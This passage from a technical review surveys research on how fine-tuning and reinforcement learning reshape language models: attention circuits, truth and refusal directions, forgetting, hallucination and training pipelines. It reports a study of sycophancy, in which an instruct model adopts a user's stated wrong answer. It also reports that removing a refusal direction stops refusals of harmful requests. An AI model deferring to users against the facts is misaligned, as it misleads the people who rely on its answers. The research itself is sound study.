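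Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can continue with "basketball" from the prompt or "football" from memory. The team scored each attention head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the two answers. They then compared the highest-scoring heads in the base and instruct versions of three models.

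Overlap here means the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine heads have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, while random lists would rarely score above about 0.05. The team also calculated overlap for the 50 most important connections between components.

| Model | Follows a short false claim, base → instruct | Follows a detailed false passage, base → instruct | Overlap of heads | Overlap of connections |
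| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 26% | 98% → 95% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65% → 22% | 100% → 88% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% → 37% | 100% → 99% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The instruct models were much less likely to accept a short false claim, even though mostly the same heads were involved. This resistance nearly disappeared when the claim came with several sentences of invented evidence.

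The team confirmed that these heads affect the answer. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt made the base models follow false claims 31 to 83 percentage points less often. The drop was only 10 to 34 points in the instruct models, partly because they followed false claims less often to begin with. Suppressing random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that tuning kept the heads that settle such conflicts. The evidence that it kept the connections is weaker, because the overlap depends on how many connections are counted. For Qwen, the overlap was 0.67 for the top 10 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. The experiment also doesn't show which weight changes made the models more sceptical. The same heads could behave differently because tuning changed their own weights or because earlier layers now send them different information. The instruct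 models also received plain text without their chat template, so they might behave differently in a conversation.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a circuit that tuning strengthened. They studied science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user says something like "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. A few attention heads in the earlier layers pass on the user's opinion, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieve the answer. When they replaced the output of four early heads with the same heads' output from a run without the opinion, the share of answers in which the model agreed with the user fell from 100% to 13.5%.

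They then repeated the search in the base model. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same, as were nine of the ten most important late heads. The late heads had almost exactly the same effect in both models, but the instruct model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

The second figure makes the strengthening look somewhat larger than it was. The team picked the heads that were strongest in the instruct model, and heads picked this way tend to look weaker in other models. Across all the early heads, effects in the instruct model rose about 1.3 times as steeply as in the base model. The prompts also differed, because only the instruct model received a chat template. Still, the base model already had most of the circuit for giving in to a stated opinion, and some of its heads apparently became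 more influential during later training. Llama's instruct model had gone through several training stages, and this experiment cannot show which one was responsible.

Pandere and colleagues describe two earlier studies of fine-tuning with similar results. Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects and people in a text. In 2025 Xu Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on arithmetic kept the important components but changed the connections between them.

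One result, from *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026), fits less easily with the others. The study had seven base models and eight instruct models classify words as living or nonliving, with each word appearing four times. Repetition made the base models much more confident in the correct answer, regardless of how many other words separated the repetitions. The instruct models gained less, and for most of them the gain shrank as the gap between repetitions grew. Repetition made the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 instruct model less confident in the correct answer.

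Ren and Wang then disabled attention heads that look back to earlier occurrences of a word. This sharply reduced the effect of repetition in the base models but not in the instruct models, which suggests that the instruct models rely less on these heads. However, repetition had helped the instruct models less to begin with, so there was less of an effect to remove. The instruct models may have developed a different mechanism, or they may still have the old one and use it less.

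### Facts and truthfulness

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined whether post-training changes a model's stored facts, representation of truth, refusal and confidence. Unlike most of the circuit studies, they included models whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the base model with Meta's instruct model and with the supervised version of Tülu 3. Meta and Ai2 trained these two models separately from the same base, so a difference between them doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

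To locate facts inside each model, the team gave it pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They copied activations from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this moved the answer towards "true". The maps were nearly the same for all three models. Both tuned models' maps correlated with the base model's at about 0.98 or higher, even for facts taken from Tülu 3's training data.

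These correlations are somewhat inflated because the team set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps. The team also made the maps by copying activations, so they show where a model uses a fact, which may not be where its weights store it.

Du and colleagues also copied activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned models, but copying in the other direction often failed. Evidently, the tuned models can still use the base model's way of representing facts and have also developed others.

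To study truthfulness, the team subtracted a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. The resulting direction can help classify new statements as true or false. On the supervised model's activations, the base model's direction classified statements about as accurately as the supervised model's own direction, with differences of at most 2.2 percentage points. For the instruct model, the largest difference was 3.8 points.

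Adding the direction to a model's activations can make the model call a false statement true, and subtracting it can make the model call a true statement false. The base model's direction worked in the tuned models about as well as their own directions did. This is causal evidence that the tuned models still use much the same representation of truth, at least for simple statements with a "true" or "false" answer. It doesn't show whether their longer responses are truthful.

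### Refusal and confidence

Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless requests. In separate tests, they removed it from the activations to see whether the model would stop refusing harmful requests, and added it to see whether the model would start refusing harmless ones. The table shows each model's refusal rate on 100 requests of each kind.

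| Requests and intervention | Base | Supervised only | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

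Supervised fine-tuning alone on Tülu 3's data mix, including its safety examples, raised refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 99%, so refusal does not require reinforcement learning.

The team concludes that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version is of limited use afterwards. The results for Meta's instruct model clearly support this. The results for the supervised model are more mixed, because adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. The supervised model still refused 79% of harmful requests after its own direction was removed, so a single direction does not explain most of its refusals.

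The two tuned models had more in common with each other. Removing the supervised model's direction from the instruct model cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 36%. The two developers used different data but apparently produced partly similar mechanisms from the same base model.

Tuned models are often more confident than their base models, meaning that they give a higher probability to the token they choose. Du and colleagues checked whether "entropy neurons" could explain this. These neurons, in the last feed-forward layer, can sharpen or flatten the probability distribution over tokens while hardly changing which token ranks first.

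The base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. The team concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. But they identified the neurons from weights alone and did not test the effect of changing them. Earlier layers could still activate the same neurons more or less strongly after tuning, and this comparison would not detect it.

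## 2022 to 2026: What instruction fine-tuning damages, and how reinforcement learning compares

A model uses the same weights to recall facts, translate, write code and follow instructions, so a gradient step for one task can make a correct answer on another less likely. If the fine-tuning data has no examples of the other task, no training signal corrects this. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s and call it catastrophic forgetting. In the experiments below, "forgetting" only means that a model now fails at something it used to get right. The ability may still be in the weights but harder to bring out.

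### The losses in InstructGPT

The best-known early case came from reinforcement learning. During that stage of InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall below GPT-3's on DROP, HellaSwag, French-to-English translation and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They called this an "alignment tax". The earlier supervised stage doesn't seem to have caused the decline, at least on DROP, where the supervised model did about as well as GPT-3 when the prompt included examples.

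The remedy was to mix pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. Training then tried to maximise the average of:

reward − β × log(p_RL / p_SFT) + γ × log p_RL(pretraining text)

Here p_RL is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and p_SFT is the probability that the supervised model gives to a response. The losses appeared even with the β term, which keeps the model close to the supervised one. The γ term is the ordinary pretraining objective. Adding it greatly reduced the losses and hardly changed which outputs the contractors preferred.

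Outsiders often can't apply this remedy to open models, because they don't have the pretraining text.

### More examples, worse answers

Supervised fine-tuning can also do damage, even when the training data consists of simple factual questions. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on questions about places, then tested them on new questions with no documents to consult. Before fine-tuning, they had each base model complete every fact many times and sorted the facts into five groups by how often the model was right. The test score is the average over the five groups.

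The models did best after training on 240 examples. Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 percentage points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240 when both sets contained facts that the base model had never got right. The drop reached 13.7 points when the smaller set instead contained facts that the base model got right between a quarter and half of the time. Training on the larger set also took 240 updates instead of 30, so longer training may have caused part of the drop.

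Ye and colleagues then returned the weights that had changed most to their pretrained values. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores after training on 1,920 examples.

| Weights restored | Trained on never-right facts | Trained on the best-known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0 | 55.2 |
| 1% | 46.7 | 55.9 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The 20% of weights that changed most accounted for about 92% of the total change. Undoing that change raised the score by almost 10 points in one case, and scores on the training questions improved too. The team concludes that up to 90% of the changes did not improve the model's knowledge.

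The last row needs a different explanation. The model probably stopped answering in the short form that the test required. It can't have lost its facts, because restoring every weight would give the base model, which knew many of them. The weights restored between the last two rows held only about 2% of the total change, so some of the smallest changes seem to have made the model answer questions at all.

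Restoring weights is also a risky repair. Restoring 40% lowered the scores of models trained on two of the other groups to 22.1 and 6.9.

### Facts that are new to the model

The most harmful data in that experiment consisted of facts the model didn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, had tested this kind of data on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts across ten prompts. They varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size.

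The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the team stopped training after 5 to 10 passes, at the best score on separate questions, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and it answered more test questions wrongly. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

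Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.5%. It should score about 36.4% after also learning the unknown half.

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. Training on unknown facts alone left the model with 95.6% accuracy on the best-known test facts at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Gekhman and colleagues treat such wrong answers as hallucinations, or made-up answers.

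One common explanation is that training a model to state things it doesn't know teaches it to guess. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests this against two alternatives: that new facts use up limited storage, and that they interfere with similar facts. The researchers first repeated the original result with newer models. When they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

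They then invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points, but with identifiers it never fell by more than 4.

This is strong evidence against a simple shortage of storage, but weaker evidence against guessing, because a model might learn to guess only about places whose names look like those in the training data.

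Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of memory, in which each place has a vector of length 1. Suppose a gradient step on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by some amount. Its effect on Milan is then:

change for Milan = change for Bergadena × overlap of the two vectors

The overlap is the vectors' cosine similarity. It averaged 0.71 between realistic names and real cities, and 0.45 between identifiers and real cities. If the score of "Greece" for Bergadena rose by 1, its score for Milan would rise by 0.71. "Greece" would then overtake "Italy" if "Italy" had led by 0.5 and its own score stayed the same. With an overlap of 0.45, "Italy" would keep its lead.

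Results for two intermediate kinds of name supported this account. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss rose with the overlap, from 2.1 points for identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate kinds and 10.3 for realistic names. The account predicts this order but not the size of the losses.

#### Two ways to limit the damage

Training only the attention weights stopped the model from learning new facts but still let it learn to answer questions, and accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93%. Training only the feed-forward weights did as much damage as training all the weights.

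Developers who want the model to learn the new facts can use self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then trained the model on all the data, penalizing it when its output probabilities differed from the copy's. Its score on other facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and it learned nearly as many new facts. Penalties that held the weights near their earlier values worked much less well.

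They also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, which is closer to ordinary instruction fine-tuning. Both columns of scores are percentages.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention weights only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

The paper emphasises that ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any run, but that was only about 2.6 points below the base model. Ordinary instruction data therefore did far less harm here than a dataset in which half the examples were unknown facts.

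### Filling gaps in code

Fine-tuning can also weaken a skill by teaching the model a different way to respond. In pretraining, code models often learn to fill a gap between two pieces of code, a skill code editors use to suggest missing lines. Chang, Ho and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of seven models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026). The instruct versions did worse in 18 of 21 comparisons on filling gaps, but better in all 14 comparisons on completing a function from a written description.

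The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder solved in four of the tests. SAFIM and ClassEval-Infilling involve filling gaps, and the other two involve completing functions.

| Test | 7B, base → instruct | 14B, base → instruct | 32B, base → instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFIM | 48.0 → 46.4 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 |
| ClassEval-Infilling | 79.9 → 74.9 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 80.1 |
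| BigCodeBench | 39.7 → 46.5 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 54.6 → 59.9 |
| ClassEval-Completion | 35.9 → 58.3 | 36.1 → 63.6 | 54.8 → 59.6 |

The DeepSeek results are less reliable. On one gap-filling test, the smallest DeepSeek model apparently fell from 62.0% to 24.1%, a relative loss of 61%. But the paper also counts the problems that only one version solved, and the instruct version solved 103 of these while the other version solved 48. The team may have processed the outputs differently in the two analyses.

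Some failures occur because the model keeps writing after it has filled the gap. In one example, the instruct model filled the gap but then added further conditional branches, which broke the program. A model that fails this way may still be able to produce the missing line.

To isolate the effect of supervised training, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on public instruction data and tested it at 12 points during training. The model got better at following instructions and generally worse at filling gaps, so supervised training alone can produce the trade-off.

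### Counting answers lost and gained

An average score can understate forgetting. If a model loses 15 correct answers on a 100-question test and gains 5 others, its score falls by only 10 points. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore counted losses and gains separately in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026), using nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a training stage.

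They also corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. With k options and accuracies a before training and b after it, the share of answers that chance alone should turn from right to wrong is:

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, the correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%. Subtracting it would reduce the lost answers from 15 to 13 and the gained answers from 5 to 3.

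Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, by the standard of Harmon and colleagues, who call losses below about 10% low and those from 10 to 20% moderate. The worst losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge. Instruction tuning also brought substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models lost less. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics caused similar losses but brought few gains in other subjects.

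These figures include more than lost knowledge. The base models' prompts contained worked examples and the instruct models' prompts did not, which may account for some of the changes. The models also chose their tokens partly at random. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly will go from right to wrong in a quarter of paired tests without any training, and the correction for guessing removes only part of this effect.

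Some models also answered in the wrong form. One model trained on code reasoning gave numbers when the question asked for a letter.

### RL's Razor

Harmon and colleagues reported supervised training and reinforcement learning together in their results for reasoning models because the two had similar effects. Controlled experiments, however, have found a large difference. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of the instruct version of Qwen 2.5 3B on each of three tasks: mathematics, science questions and tool use. They varied the settings and used supervised fine-tuning for some copies and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers for others. Among models with the same score on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their performance on unrelated tests.

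Of the measurements the team tested, the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task's inputs best predicted forgetting under both methods. They call reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions with a small divergence "RL's Razor".

A small image-recognition network shows how two equally correct solutions can differ in this way. The team trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. Suppose the starting network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.4 in total. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is:

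KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new × log(p_new / p_old)

One solution that is always correct drops the odd digits and scales up the rest, which gives "4" a probability of 0.83 and "8" a probability of 0.17. Its divergence is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Another such solution always outputs "8", and its divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

Reinforcement learning samples from the network's own outputs and strengthens the correct ones, so it tends towards the solution closest to the starting network. Supervised training fits the network to whatever labels it is given, even if that moves it far from where it started.

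In this network, the divergence explained nearly all the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. The best fit came from taking the divergence in the other direction, with the old and new probabilities swapped in the formula. For the language models, the R² was 0.71, a good but much weaker fit. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly in the image network, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how the team measured it.

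The team also calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage here therefore came from the outputs it trained on.

### A weaker link with KL divergence

In a concurrent study, *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that the model's own outputs are important, but they found a looser connection with KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen instruct models on exact instructions, exam questions or arithmetic puzzles. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tests, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

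| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
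| Qwen 2.5 7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the models then learned less of the new task.

Across the runs, KL divergence and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, equivalent to an R² of about 0.27, the share of the variation that a straight line would explain. Combining different tasks may partly explain why the correlation was weak, since divergences were far larger for the puzzles than for the other two tasks. But the relationship also failed within a single task. After training on exam questions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points with one set of supervised data, but had a divergence of 9.2 and lost only 11.9 points with another.

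Chen and colleagues removed other parts of the reinforcement learning method to see whether they mattered. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on exact instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm learned the tasks less well but still forgot little.

They then tried supervised training on the model's own correct answers. The model still forgot a great deal when it wrote all the answers before training began, but little or nothing when it wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. To limit forgetting, the answers have to come from something close to the current version of the model.

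The poor result with answers written beforehand is a problem for a simple version of RL's Razor. Keeping only a model's correct answers corresponds to the scaled-up solution in the digit example, which has the smallest possible divergence. In practice the divergence was several times larger than with reinforcement learning, possibly because the model learned to repeat a few particular answers instead of the full range it would have given.

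Both studies narrowly trained models that were already assistants. They are good evidence that teaching such a model one more task with someone else's answers can damage it, but weaker evidence about a base model trained on a broad mix of instructions, where Harmon and colleagues found moderate losses at most. Reinforcement learning can also cause losses, as it did with InstructGPT. InstructGPT's reward came from a learned model of people's preferences, while both of these studies rewarded answers that a program could check.

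### The place of instruction fine-tuning in current pipelines

Despite the forgetting, most developers still begin with supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model sometimes produces. If a base model almost never gives a correct answer in the required form, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use supervised fine-tuning first, then preference training, then reinforcement learning.

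In an experiment called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek skipped the supervised stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3, rewarding correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Ai2 also trained versions of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Instructions and worked solutions in mid-training may have prepared such base models for reinforcement learning.

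DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning twice to make DeepSeek-R1. It first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model generated solutions, and DeepSeek combined the good ones with other material, such as writing and factual questions, to make a set of about 800,000 examples. It then went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on this set and applied reinforcement learning again. Restarting from the base model discarded the weight changes from the first round, but training on the new examples gave the model much of what the earlier one had learned.

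DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning to train smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 in one supervised stage, then with reinforcement learning in one subject area after another. Scores in some areas fell during training. To recover them, NVIDIA had the model write answers and trained it to match the probabilities that the strongest earlier version in each area assigned to those answers.
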